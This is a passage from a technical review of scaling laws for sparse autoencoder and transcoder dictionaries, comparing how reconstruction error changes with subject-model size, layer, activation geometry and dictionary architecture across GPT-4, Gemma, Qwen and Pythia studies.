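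## How do the laws change with model size and layer?

The joint law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 describes one layer of one model. Applying it to another model or layer requires knowing how its coefficients change. There is little published evidence on the effect of model size, but more on the effect of layer, because Gemma Scope has dictionaries for every layer of two models.

### Larger subject models

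Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on a series of models of increasing size, including GPT-4, that share an architecture and a training setup. They kept $k$ at 32 and took activations five-sixths of the way through each model. Dictionaries for larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. The scaling exponents were also worse for larger models, so each doubling of the dictionary removed a smaller share of the error.

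Holding $k$ constant may cause part of this. If a larger model represents more concepts on each token, 32 latents cover a smaller share of them. The same effect may occur within a single model. In GPT-2 small, later tokens in a passage are harder to reconstruct than earlier ones, and the team hypothesizes that the residual stream contains more concepts at later positions.

The joint law shows roughly how a shortage of active latents affects the curve. Suppose a model has twice as many concepts per token as GPT-4, so that 32 latents describe it only as well as 16 describe GPT-4. Going from $k=32$ to $k=16$ lowers the width exponent from 0.163 to 0.133 and raises the predicted error at 131,072 latents from 0.419 to 0.470. Getting back to 0.419 at $k=16$ would take a dictionary about five times as large. The lower exponent and higher error both match the direction of the result, although $k=16$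 is below the range of the fit.

A larger model may also represent more rare concepts, which would require more latents in total, regardless of how many are active on each token. If the cause is a shortage of active latents, raising $k$ with model size should restore much of the slope, whereas a longer tail of rare concepts would require wider dictionaries. An experiment at a single $k$ cannot distinguish between these explanations.

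The comparison also did not produce a formula that includes the subject model's size. It shows that a dictionary size that works for one model will probably be too small for a larger one, but it does not show how much larger the dictionary needs to be.

### Open model families

Google has released dictionaries that would suit a more detailed comparison. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU dictionaries for five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At four depths in each model, the residual stream has dictionaries of about 16,000, 64,000, 256,000 and 1 million latents, with target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. That makes 240 combinations, with four sizes per curve, which is enough to fit a floor for each curve. No one seems to have published such a fit across the five models.

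Any attempt must account for the learning rate, which McDougall and colleagues set to $7\times10^{-5}$ for every run. Under the $1/\sqrt{n}$ rule from GPT-4, a dictionary with 1 million latents needs one-eighth the learning rate of one with 16,000. The rule may not carry over to JumpReLU dictionaries, but if it does, using a single rate favours some sizes over others and changes the slope.

The dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen models are less suitable. In *Qwen-Scope* (2026), every dictionary for a dense model has 16 latents per activation dimension, which gives about 32,000 latents for the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 64,000 for the one with 8 billion. Each dense model therefore has only one dictionary size, so it is impossible to fit a width exponent. The mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, have two dictionary sizes, but the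 smaller dictionary has $k=50$ and the larger has $k=100$, so any difference in error between them combines the effects of $n$ and $k$.

Dictionaries from different suites can also differ in the model version and text used to train them. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents another suite for Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. It uses the instruction-tuned models and an open collection of educational web text, whereas *Qwen-Scope* mostly uses the base models and Alibaba's own pretraining data. A gap in error between the two suites could therefore come from the model, the text or the training recipe.

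### Very large activations

Error levels also depend on how researchers treat the few tokens whose activation vectors are extremely long. In GPT-2 small, the first token of a passage has an activation vector more than ten times as long as those of other tokens, except at the first and last layers. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work that explains these long vectors as attention sinks.

Suppose the first of 64 tokens has an activation ten times as long as each of the others. Its squared length is then 100 times as large, so it accounts for 61% of the total. A dictionary that reconstructs this token perfectly and has an error of 0.30 on each of the others has an overall error of only 0.12, measured as a share of squared length. At a layer without the long activation, the same performance on ordinary tokens would give an error of about 0.30, so a single token can create an apparent difference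 between layers.

Scaling every activation to the same length, as was done for GPT-4, removes most of this problem. Other groups drop tokens instead. The Qwen Team, for example, filtered out activations with extremely large norms. This filter affects the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters most, because these activations were most common in them.

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measures the effect on public dictionaries by comparing how much variance they leave unexplained in total and in the "content" that remains after the massive component is set aside. One dictionary of 16,000 latents at layer 6 of the smaller Gemma 2 model leaves 22.6% of the total variance and 23.8% of the content variance unexplained. The Gemma dictionaries exclude the start-of-text token, which probably helps keep the gap small.

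### Error from layer to layer

Gao and colleagues chose their layers partly using a sweep through GPT-2 small. Normalised error was lowest in the early layers and rose with depth until the last two layers, where it fell. The best learning rate varied by less than a factor of two between locations. Early layers needed noticeably more tokens to converge.

Lower reconstruction error did not always mean less damage to the subject model. When the team replaced activations with their reconstructions, next-token prediction got worse with each later layer, including the last two. Dictionaries trained on the final layer also seemed qualitatively worse than those trained on layer 8, which became the standard choice for GPT-2 small.

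Zaher and colleagues extended the comparison to all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, using 312 dictionaries for the smaller model and 532 for the larger. They divided each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation, then averaged over the middle 90% of tokens because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the average.

In both Gemma models, the error rises through the early layers, peaks around the middle, dips, and then rises sharply at the end. Using more active latents lowers the error at every layer but doesn't change this pattern. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the error falls in the last two layers. The two studies also process activations differently, so it is unclear how much of this difference comes from the models.

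At an L0 of 50, the width exponent from the fits without a floor starts high, falls to a low in the middle layers, peaks about five-sixths of the way through the model and drops again towards the end. Extra latents therefore help least around the depth where the error is highest.

The first two layers of the 9B model do not fit the pattern. In these layers, the dictionary with 128,000 latents has a higher error than the one with 16,000 at the same L0. A larger dictionary should always be able to match a smaller one, so the problem is probably in the training. If early layers need more tokens to converge in Gemma, as they do in GPT-2 small, the large dictionaries in these layers may have been the furthest from convergence when training stopped.

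Zaher and colleagues argue that the uneven training of the Gemma dictionaries doesn't invalidate their comparison of layers, because they try to predict the exponents as measured. But if some layers converge more slowly, part of the variation they predict across the profile comes from some dictionaries being further from convergence than others.

### Four measures of shape

Zaher and colleagues attribute the differences between layers to the shape of the activations. They suppose that each layer's activations lie near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the activation space, and that a more curved manifold takes more sets of latents to approximate. They describe each layer's manifold with four numbers.

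Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions one can move in while staying on the surface. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two, even though it sits in three-dimensional space. The estimate is based on the ratio of an activation's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. The second neighbour is typically 1.41 times as far away as the first in two dimensions, but only 1.04 times as far in 20. At the six layers where the study fits a floor, the estimates are about 15 to 26, while the activations have 2,304 or 3,584 dimensions.

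Multi-scale curvature measures how much the share of variance left unexplained by a flat fit grows when the fit covers an activation's 200 nearest neighbours instead of its 30 nearest. Both fits use the same number of directions, which comes from the estimated intrinsic dimension. The unexplained share should stay about the same if the surface is flat, and it grows if the surface is curved.

Tangent variation measures how much the flat fit rotates between an activation and its five nearest neighbours, from 0 when the fits are parallel to 1 when they are perpendicular. Heterogeneity measures how much the intrinsic dimension estimates vary within a small neighbourhood.

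Intrinsic dimension and heterogeneity peak in the middle of the model and then decline. The two curvature measures rise through the early layers and stay high.

### Predicting the exponent

The team then fitted a straight line to the width exponents against each measure on a logarithmic scale. In the table, $R^2$ is the share of the variation between layers that the line explains. The "left out" columns show how well a line fitted to all the other layers predicts each layer's exponent.

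| Measure | $R^2$, 2B | Left out, 2B | $R^2$, 9B | Left out, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Tangent variation | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Heterogeneity | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| All four | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

Layers with more curvature have smaller exponents, and curvature alone predicts the exponents very well. A line fitted to the 2B layers also predicts the 9B exponents with an $R^2$ of 0.92, and a line fitted to the 9B layers predicts the 2B exponents with an $R^2$ of 0.97. The result holds for L0 values from 16 to 75 and when the errors come from Wikipedia text instead of web text.

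It is much harder to tell which aspect of the shape matters, because the four measures largely rise and fall together. The two curvature measures have a correlation of 0.98. On the 9B model, all four measures together predict left-out layers less well than curvature alone.

The curvature measure can be positive even when the surface is flat. If the intrinsic dimension is 20, the best 20 directions always capture at least two-thirds of the variance among 30 neighbours, because 30 neighbours span at most 30 directions. Among 200 neighbours, 20 directions can capture far less. If activations contain noise spread over many dimensions, the fit to 200 neighbours will miss more of the variance than the fit to 30, even on a flat surface. A high value may therefore partly reflect noise, which flattens error curves even without curvature, as the experiment with Gaussian random vectors showed.

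### Shape or depth

Neighbouring layers have almost the same exponent, with a correlation between one layer and the next of 0.96 in the 2B model and 0.99 in the 9B model. One missing layer is therefore easy to predict from the rest, and any quantity that changes smoothly with depth might predict it well. For a harder test, Zaher and colleagues left out blocks of 6 to 11 adjacent layers, plus one more layer on each side, and compared their measures with smooth curves in depth. They calculated the exponents directly from two dictionary sizes, which excluded the first layer of the 9B model.

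| Predictor | $R^2$, 2B | Blocks left out, 2B | $R^2$, 9B | Blocks left out, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic curve in depth | 0.93 | −0.29 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Quartic curve in depth | 0.94 | −17.70 | 0.97 | −9.47 |
| Cubic spline in depth | 0.99 | −1.16 | 0.99 | −0.86 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| Multi-scale curvature | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Dimension and curvature | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

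A negative value means the prediction is worse than always guessing the average. The depth curves match the layers they were fitted to almost perfectly but fail on the blocks left out of the fit. Dimension and curvature together still predict those blocks well.

The test puts depth at a disadvantage. Polynomials often extrapolate poorly, whereas the shape measures are taken directly from the missing layers. Any other measured property that varies similarly across layers would have the same advantage, but the comparison doesn't include one. A simple one to add would be the number of principal components needed to capture 90% of a layer's variance.

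Another check supports this more cautious reading. The shape measures could not predict the variation in the exponent that remained after fitting a spline in depth, and depth could not predict what remained after removing the effect of shape. At most 3.7% of the variation remained in either case, so depth and shape explain nearly the same variation.

Neighbouring layers are similar, so the 68 layers also provide much less evidence than 68 independent observations would. To account for this, the team slid the exponent profile along the layers and checked whether any other alignment matched the shape measures just as well. None did in either model. With 26 and 41 possible positions, the p-values are 0.038 and 0.024, which are the lowest the test can produce but not overwhelming evidence.

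### Artificial surfaces

Since curvature and dimension vary together in Gemma, Zaher and colleagues designed their 150 artificial surfaces so that they could vary the two independently. Each point on a surface has the form

$$x(z)=Uz+\frac{a}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{j=1}^{m}v_j\cos(w_j\cdot z+\phi_j),$$

where $z$ is a random point with $d$ coordinates. The first term places it on a flat $d$-dimensional subspace of a 128-dimensional space. The second adds $m=256$ waves, which bend the subspace in random directions $v_j$ with random frequencies $w_j$ and phases $\phi_j$. The amplitude $a$ sets how strongly the surface bends. The dimension $d$ ranges from 4 to 16 and the amplitude from about 0.3 to 5, except on 13 surfaces that are exactly flat.

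The researchers trained TopK dictionaries with $k=32$ and 256 to 4,096 latents on every surface. They trained all sizes on fresh points under the same stopping rule, which avoids the uneven training of the Gemma dictionaries. They then compared two quantities: the slope of the error curve, again without a floor, and the error remaining at 4,096 latents.

The analysis covers the 113 curved surfaces with at least seven dimensions. Near any point, a curved surface of dimension $d$ extends in $d$ flat directions and bends into as many as $d(d+1)/2$ more. For $d=6$ this gives up to 27 directions, which 32 active latents can cover. For $d=7$ it gives up to 35, more than 32 latents can cover, so curvature starts to cause error.

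| | Dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $R^2$ for the slope | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| $R^2$ for the error at 4,096 latents | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

Intrinsic dimension mostly determines how fast the error falls, and curvature mostly determines how much is left at the largest size.

A rough calculation explains both results. Suppose that a dictionary divides the surface into patches of width $r$ and uses separate latents for each patch. The number of patches grows as $r^{-d}$, so with $n$ latents the width shrinks as $n^{-1/d}$. Within a patch, the surface departs from a flat fit by an amount proportional to its curvature $\kappa$ times $r^2$. Squaring this gives

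$$E\propto\kappa^2\,n^{-4/d}.$$

The exponent is 0.5 for eight dimensions and 0.25 for sixteen. Curvature multiplies the error at every dictionary size but does not change the exponent. Real dictionaries share latents between patches, so the exact exponent may not hold for them.

### Does curvature create a floor?

In this calculation, curvature leaves no error floor, because a larger dictionary can use different sets of latents on ever smaller patches of a curved surface. The smaller the patch, the less the surface departs from the flat space its latents span, and with unlimited latents the departure disappears. Zaher and colleagues argue that a floor remains because $k$ latents span a flat space and a curved surface departs from it however many latents the dictionary has, but this is true only of one fixed set of latents. Elsewhere they state the conclusion more carefully, as an error that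 falls only slowly over the dictionary sizes one can train.

This distinction matters for their explanation of the Gemma results. Curvature predicts the Gemma exponents best, yet it barely affects the slope on the artificial surfaces. To reconcile the two findings, they propose that curvature raises the floor, which makes the slope look shallower when the fit has no floor. But they also fitted the artificial surfaces without a floor. If curvature had raised a floor there without changing the removable error, the more curved surfaces should have had clearly shallower slopes. Instead, curvature explained little of the variation in slope ($R^2$ of 0.09), so it behaved more like a multiplier.

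The Gemma layers with enough dictionary sizes to fit a floor suggest that floors account for much of the difference between layers. At layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model, the exponent fitted without a floor falls from 0.23 to 0.12 as curvature rises, while the exponent fitted with a floor stays between 0.38 and 0.40. Applied to the range from about 16,000 to 65,000 latents, these exponents imply that adding latents without limit could remove about two-thirds of the smaller dictionary's error at the least curved layer, but only about 36% at the most curved.

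It is not yet known why the floor is higher at some layers. In each model, ranking the three layers by fitted floor gives the same order as ranking them by curvature or dimension. This match would occur by chance one time in six for one model and one time in 36 for both. Noise could produce the same order if it inflates the curvature measure, and slow convergence at some layers could contribute. The artificial surfaces also suggest that layers with higher dimension should have smaller exponents. In the 9B model, the layer with the highest dimension does have the smallest exponent, but in the 2B model, the exponent is not noticeably smaller at layers with higher dimension once the fit includes a floor.

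### The exponents of Gemma and GPT-4

The exponent at an L0 of 50 is roughly 0.15 five-sixths of the way through both Gemma 2 models, near the depth used for GPT-4. Zaher and colleagues note that this is close to GPT-4's 0.181 and see a possible similarity across architectures. But GPT-4's exponent comes from a fit with a floor, unlike the Gemma exponents.

The exponents differ more when the fits have the same form. Without a floor, GPT-4's exponent at $k=50$ is about 0.10, so the Gemma curves are about one and a half times as steep. The gap is even larger with a floor, where the exponents at the three 2B layers are 0.38 to 0.40, about twice GPT-4's.

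Gao and colleagues found smaller exponents for a larger subject model within the GPT-4 family, and GPT-4 is presumably much larger than either Gemma model. Incomplete training probably doesn't explain the gap, because it affects the largest Gemma dictionaries most and so makes the Gemma curves too shallow. However, the comparison mixes two dictionary architectures and two ways of measuring error. Within Gemma 2, the 2B and 9B models have about the same exponent at this depth, despite a fourfold difference in parameters.

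## Do ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and transcoder dictionaries scale alike?

The Gemma and GPT-4 exponents may differ partly because the Gemma dictionaries use JumpReLU and the GPT-4 dictionaries use TopK. Testing this would require training both architectures on the same activations at several dictionary sizes. Most published comparisons use a single size, so they show which architecture has the lower error at that size, but not how fast each architecture's error falls as the dictionary grows.

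Unlike a constant-factor difference in error, a difference in scaling exponent matters more as dictionaries grow. Suppose architecture B has 10% more error than architecture A, and both errors fall as $n^{-0.10}$, where $n$ is the number of latents. B then needs 2.6 times as many latents to match A at any dictionary size. If the two instead have equal error at 10,000 latents, but A's error falls as $n^{-0.12}$ and B's still falls as $n^{-0.10}$, then B has 15% more error at 10 million latents. It needs four times as many latents to match A there, and this factor keeps growing with dictionary size.

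### Matching L0

A fair comparison must also hold L0 constant, since activating more latents lowers the error. TopK sets L0 directly, but in ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries L0 can change as the dictionary grows.

The GPT-4 law shows how much this drift can distort a slope. Between 8,192 and 131,072 latents, total error at $k=32$ falls with a slope of 0.094. The apparent slope would be 0.135 if L0 doubled from 32 to 64 over that range, and 0.068 if L0 halved from 64 to 32.

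L0 could rise or fall as the dictionary grows. The JumpReLU loss of Rajamanoharan and colleagues adds a fixed penalty for each active latent, so activating another one lowers the loss only if it reduces the error by more than the penalty. According to the GPT-4 law, adding one more latent to 32 removes about a fifth more error in a dictionary of 131,072 than in one of 8,192. With the same penalty per latent, L0 would therefore rise from 32 to about 37. But feature splitting tends to lower L0, and in the ReLU dictionaries that Bussmann and Leask compared, L0 hardly changed over a 32-fold range of sizes.

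The training schedule matters too. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe starts with roughly 10,000 latents active on each token and raises the penalty coefficient from zero to its final value over the whole run. It also varies the number of training steps according to scaling laws, so two dictionaries with the same final coefficient can reach it at different speeds.

Gao and colleagues dealt with the problem by interpolating between ReLU runs on logarithmic axes. For example, if one dictionary has an error of 0.30 at an L0 of 100 and another of the same size has an error of 0.25 at an L0 of 160, the estimated error at an L0 of 128 is 0.273.

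### ReLU against TopK

With L0 matched at 128 in this way, Gao and colleagues found that error falls more steeply with $n$ for TopK than for ReLU, so TopK's advantage grows with dictionary size. They did not publish an exponent for the ReLU curve, so we can't calculate how large the gap would be at, say, 10 million latents.

Shrinkage is a likely cause. In the simplest case, the L1 penalty makes each activation too small by $\lambda/2$, so $k$ active latents with perpendicular directions contribute a squared error of $k\lambda^2/4$, regardless of dictionary size. If this added 0.05 to the normalised error at every size, the slope of the GPT-4 law for $k=128$ between 8,192 and 131,072 latents would drop from 0.121 to 0.108. The added error may not be constant, however, because the $\lambda$ needed to keep L0 at 128 may change with dictionary size.

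Gao and colleagues tested how much shrinkage contributes by keeping the decoder and each token's active latents fixed and searching for better activation values. For ReLU dictionaries, the search mostly increased the values, as expected if the penalty had made them too small, and the error fell noticeably. TopK dictionaries improved less, and their values did not tend to rise. The correction closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK, so the rest must come from the choice of active latents or from the decoder directions.

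Dead latents could flatten a ReLU curve as well. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, which used ReLU with an L1 penalty, the number of alive latents grew by about 63% each time the total doubled. If the error falls as the number of alive latents to the power −0.16, it falls as the total number of latents to the power −0.11.

At a single dictionary size of 32,768 latents, Gao and colleagues found that TopK had lower reconstruction error than ReLU at the same L0, and about the same error as the Gated architecture described below. TopK's advantage over ReLU was larger in downstream loss. Even when a TopK and a ReLU dictionary had the same reconstruction error at an L0 of 128, the subject model predicted better with the TopK reconstruction.

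### Gated and JumpReLU dictionaries at one size

A Gated dictionary computes one score to determine whether a latent is active and another to set its activation value. The L1 penalty applies only to the first, which largely prevents shrinkage of the activation values. *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) compared this design with ReLU dictionaries on three language models, the largest of which was Google's Gemma-7B. Gated dictionaries had higher loss recovered at any given L0. In typical settings, they needed half as many active latents to reach a comparable loss recovered.

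The Gated training loss takes 50% more compute, so the team gave the ReLU dictionaries 50% more latents, or about 197,000 against 131,072 on Gemma-7B. With a slope of 0.10, the extra latents lower the error by only 4%. The Gated dictionaries have a much larger advantage because they need half as many active latents. Under the GPT-4 law, doubling $k$ from 32 lowers the error about as much as quadrupling the number of latents, although that law concerns reconstruction error and not loss recovered.

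In June 2024, Anthropic repeated the comparison with its own code and found that Gated and TopK dictionaries performed about equally well, both with a clearly better trade-off between L0 and error than ReLU dictionaries. Anthropic described the results as preliminary, but it had spent more effort optimising its ReLU dictionaries than the other two, so any difference in tuning probably favoured ReLU.

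A fair comparison requires matching L0, but the same note shows that dictionaries with nearly the same L0 can still differ widely in how often their latents are active. A Gated dictionary with an L0 of 37 had 4,998 latents that were active on more than one token in a thousand, while a ReLU dictionary with an L0 of 38 had only 360.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At the same L0, JumpReLU consistently reconstructed more accurately than Gated, and as well as or slightly better than TopK. Some JumpReLU latents were very dense. Fewer than 0.06% were active on more than one token in ten, but 0.06% of the dictionary is about 79 latents, which would supply about 8 of the active latents on an average token. TopK also tended to have very dense latents, and Gated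 less so.

The Gated paper, the Anthropic note and the JumpReLU paper all compare performance levels. None of them compares the scaling slope of Gated or JumpReLU dictionaries with that of TopK.

Dictionaries with the same activation function can also have different levels of error. ProLU, an earlier dictionary, uses the same function as JumpReLU but trains its thresholds differently. Gao and colleagues found that it had higher error than TopK at 32,768 latents, whereas JumpReLU can match TopK. The results may also depend on who runs the comparison, since each team presumably knew best how to tune the method it was proposing. OpenAI's researchers found TopK best overall, while Google's found JumpReLU at least as good.

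### Routing tokens to groups of latents

In all of these architectures, the encoder scores every latent on every token. A Switch autoencoder, modeled on mixture-of-experts language models, instead divides the $n$ latents into $E$ groups. A small router picks one group for each token, and the encoder scores only the $n/E$ latents in that group. With 131,072 latents in 16 groups on GPT-2 small, scoring takes about 6.3 million multiplications per token instead of 101 million. Gao and colleagues had suggested combining autoencoders with mixtures of experts to train much larger dictionaries.

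The GPT-4 law gives rough bounds on how well this example could work at $k=32$. In the worst case, all 16 groups learn the same 8,192 latents, so the router makes no difference and the error is 0.544. In the best case, no two groups need the same latent, and the error comes close to the 0.419 of an ordinary dictionary with 131,072 latents. The error on real activations should fall in between. A concept such as French occurs on tokens that the router sends to many groups, and each group needs its own latent for it.

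A routed dictionary should have higher error than an ordinary one with the same number of latents, but lower error than an ordinary one trained with the same compute. Experiments with Switch autoencoders have found both differences.

Routing can make the curve of error against compute steeper only if the number of groups grows with the dictionary. If the number stays at 16, training takes about one-sixteenth of the compute at every size, which shifts the curve to the left without changing its slope. If the number can grow, the encoder and router together use the least compute when $E$, the number of groups, is about $\sqrt{n}$. Compute per token is then proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. If the number of tokens needed for convergence still grows as $n^{0.65}$, total compute grows as $n^{1.15}$ instead of $n^{1.65}$. A width exponent of 0.163 would then become a compute exponent of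 0.142, compared with 0.099 for an ordinary dictionary.

However, more groups also mean more copies of common concepts, so the width exponent would probably fall and cancel part of this gain. The program must also skip the groups that the router did not pick, because scoring every latent and then setting the other groups to zero saves no encoder compute.

### Transcoders against autoencoders

Reconstruction errors are not directly comparable between transcoders and autoencoders, because a transcoder must also imitate the MLP sublayer's computation.

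Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, therefore compared the two by replacing an MLP sublayer's output with each dictionary's output and measuring how much the subject model's prediction loss rose. All the dictionaries used TopK and were trained on 8 billion tokens.

They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from input to output:

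$$f(x)=W_2\,\text{TopK}(W_1x+b_1)+W_{\text{skip}}\,x+b_2.$$

For a given set of $k$ active latents, an ordinary transcoder's output can change in at most $k$ independent directions as the input changes, while an MLP sublayer's output can change in more. The skip term can reproduce the part of the sublayer's behaviour that is the same linear function on every token, so the latents only need to model the rest.

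| Subject model | Latents | $k$ | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia 410M | 65,536 | 32 | 0.49% | — | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.50% | — | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 131,072 | 32 | 1.60% | — | 0.53% |

The last three columns give the increase in prediction loss. Skip transcoders had the smallest increase in every row, between 12% and 67% below the autoencoder's. Ordinary transcoders did worse than autoencoders in both rows that include them. Their loss rose when $k$ doubled. More active latents should lower it, which suggests that at least one of those two runs trained badly.

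The comparison at equal $k$ is not quite even, because L0 excludes the transcoder's linear skip term. On Pythia 160M, with 768-dimensional activations, this linear map has only about 1% as many weights as the rest of the transcoder, but it is fully active on every token. An autoencoder can't use a skip term in the same way, because a linear map from a vector to itself could simply copy the vector and leave nothing for the latents to reconstruct.

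The table can't be used to estimate a slope because the larger dictionaries were trained on different subject models. Paulo and colleagues did train dictionaries of 32,768, 65,536 and 131,072 latents on Pythia 160M. At all three sizes, skip transcoders increased the loss less and had latents that were easier to explain, but the team did not fit a curve for any of the dictionaries.

### Cross-layer transcoders

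*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The latents in these transcoders also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers. The transcoders had between 300,000 and 10 million latents in total across layers for the small model, and between 300,000 and 30 million for Haiku.

To evaluate them, the team replaced all the MLP sublayers with the transcoder and measured how often the most likely next token stayed the same. This share rose with the number of latents and was higher than for separate transcoders at each layer with the same total number of latents. It reached 50% for the largest transcoder on the 18-layer model. The test used only tokens that the original model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes many easy tokens.

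This shows that cross-layer transcoders get better as they grow, but it doesn't give a scaling exponent. The share of matches must eventually level off because it cannot exceed 100%, and it also depends on how errors build up from layer to layer. The number of active latents could also change with size, because the training penalty only approximates a count of them and doesn't fix it. Ameisen and colleagues used JumpReLU with a penalty proportional to $\tanh(c\,a)$, where $a$ is a latent's activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vectors. With $c=4$, the value in Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, a latent at $a=0.5$ already incurs 96% of the maximum penalty.

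Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, point out that the effects of $n$ and L0 cannot be separated in such a series. They replaced JumpReLU with a version of TopK that ranks the latents of all layers together and keeps a fixed total on each token. The subject model was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. With a budget of 10 active latents per layer, or 360 in total, the unexplained variance followed

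$$E\propto m^{-0.16},$$

where $m$ is the number of latents per layer. With $m$ fixed at 32,768, it followed

$$E\propto k^{-0.13},$$

where $k$ is the average number of active latents per layer. Doubling the dictionary therefore lowers the error by about 11%, and doubling the active latents lowers it by about 9%.

At 32,768 latents per layer, they also compared levels.

| Cross-layer transcoder | Active latents per token | Unexplained variance | Dead latents |
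|---|---|---|---|
| TopK over all layers | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% |
| TopK within each layer | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% |
| BatchTopK over all layers | 289 | 29.04% | — |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% |

Choosing active latents across all layers, instead of giving each layer 10, lowered the error by 2%. Based on the two exponents, that is the same gain as having about 14% more latents. Most of the budget moved to the middle layers, where reconstruction is hardest. Layer 16 received 14.4 active latents on average and the last layer only 0.9. Reconstruction improved in the first 27 layers and got worse in the last nine. Methods compared at the same total L0 can therefore differ widely in L0 at individual layers.

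JumpReLU had 19% more error than TopK over all layers, even though it activated more latents. The second power law predicts that its error would be about 33% at an L0 of 360. Dead latents can explain only part of the gap, because under the first power law, having 59% of latents alive instead of 97% should raise the dictionary's error by about 8%.

This result conflicts with the good performance of JumpReLU on Gemma 2 9B, and the training setup may explain why. Zhuo and colleagues used a penalty proportional to the squared distance between L0 and a target of 360. The slope of this penalty approaches zero near the target, so the benefit of better reconstruction outweighs it and L0 stops falling before it reaches the target, in this case at 452. They also found that many latents died if L0 fell too quickly. The Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries were trained with the same type of penalty, so scaling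 laws fitted to them should use the measured L0, not the target.

BatchTopK had the lowest error during training, 26.98%, but this rose to 29.04% once fixed thresholds replaced the selection across a batch. The thresholds were too high, especially for rare latents, so only 289 latents were active per token. According to the power law in $k$, the lower L0 accounts for a little over a third of the increase.

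### How much two doublings can show

Both power laws for cross-layer transcoders cover only a fourfold range, with $m$ from 8,192 to 32,768 and $k$ from 5 to 20. Larger runs take a lot of compute because each layer's latents have separate decoder directions for their own layer and every later one. With 36 layers, the 666 decoder matrices contain about 89 billion weights at the largest size, roughly eleven times as many as the subject model has.

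Over such a short range, a power law with a floor looks almost the same as one without. The pure power law gives errors of 0.338 at 8,192 latents per layer, 0.302 at 16,384 and 0.271 at 32,768. A curve with a floor of 0.15 and an exponent of 0.32 matches the first and last values and gives 0.301 in the middle, a difference of 0.6%. At a million latents per layer, the predicted error is 0.155 without the floor and 0.190 with it.

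The exponents therefore describe well how the error changes between 8,000 and 33,000 latents per layer, but they are weak evidence about larger transcoders. Zhuo and colleagues trained every size on 3.2 billion tokens with the same learning rate. They chose that many tokens because the loss had levelled off by then, but if the largest transcoders were slightly further from convergence than the smaller ones, the true width exponent is higher.

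They describe both exponents as of the same order as those of the GPT-4 law, which is true but imprecise. Over the same fourfold ranges, that law gives a slope in width of 0.07 if one counts latents per layer and 0.09 if one counts them across all layers, about half the measured 0.16. For the number of active latents, $k$, the law gives 0.14 or 0.16, close to the measured 0.13. That similarity may be a coincidence, because all four values are extrapolations beyond the law's data and a cross-layer transcoder also solves a different problem.

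### Measured exponents

The table below separates exponents of the error above a fitted floor from slopes of the total error, because the two are not comparable. Some slopes come from the fitted curves rather than a separate fit. A dash means no value is available.

JumpReLU dictionaries on Gemma 2 alone have slopes between 0.08 and 0.23, depending on the layer and the range of sizes. These slopes differ more than those of the TopK dictionaries on GPT-4 and Llama, so only a large difference between architectures would show up in results from different models. The comparison of ReLU and TopK at an L0 of 128 avoids this problem, but it has no published exponent for ReLU.

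| Architecture | Subject model | Latents | Held fixed | Exponent above floor | Slope of total error | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | GPT-4 | about 10,000 to 100,000 | $k=32$ | 0.163 | 0.09 | Gao and colleagues |
| TopK | GPT-4 | about 10,000 to 100,000 | $k=128$ | 0.221 | 0.12 | Gao and colleagues |
| ReLU | OpenAI GPT model | several sizes | L0 = 128 | — | shallower than TopK | Gao and colleagues |
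| BatchTopK | Llama-3.1 8B | 16,000 to 128,000 | $k=32$ | 0.486 | 0.10 | Koriagin and colleagues |
| TopK | OpenAI text embeddings | 3,072 to 12,288 | $k=16$ to 128 | — | 0.12 to 0.18 | O'Neill and colleagues |
| JumpReLU | Gemma 2 2B, three layers | at least three sizes | L0 | 0.38 to 0.40 | 0.12 to 0.23 | Zaher and colleagues |
| JumpReLU | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,000 to 1 million | L0 near 60 | 0.317 | 0.08 | Engels and colleagues |
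| Gated | Gemma-7B and others | one size per model | L0 | — | — | Rajamanoharan and colleagues |
| Skip transcoder | Pythia 160M | 32,768 to 131,072 | $k$ | — | — | Paulo and colleagues |
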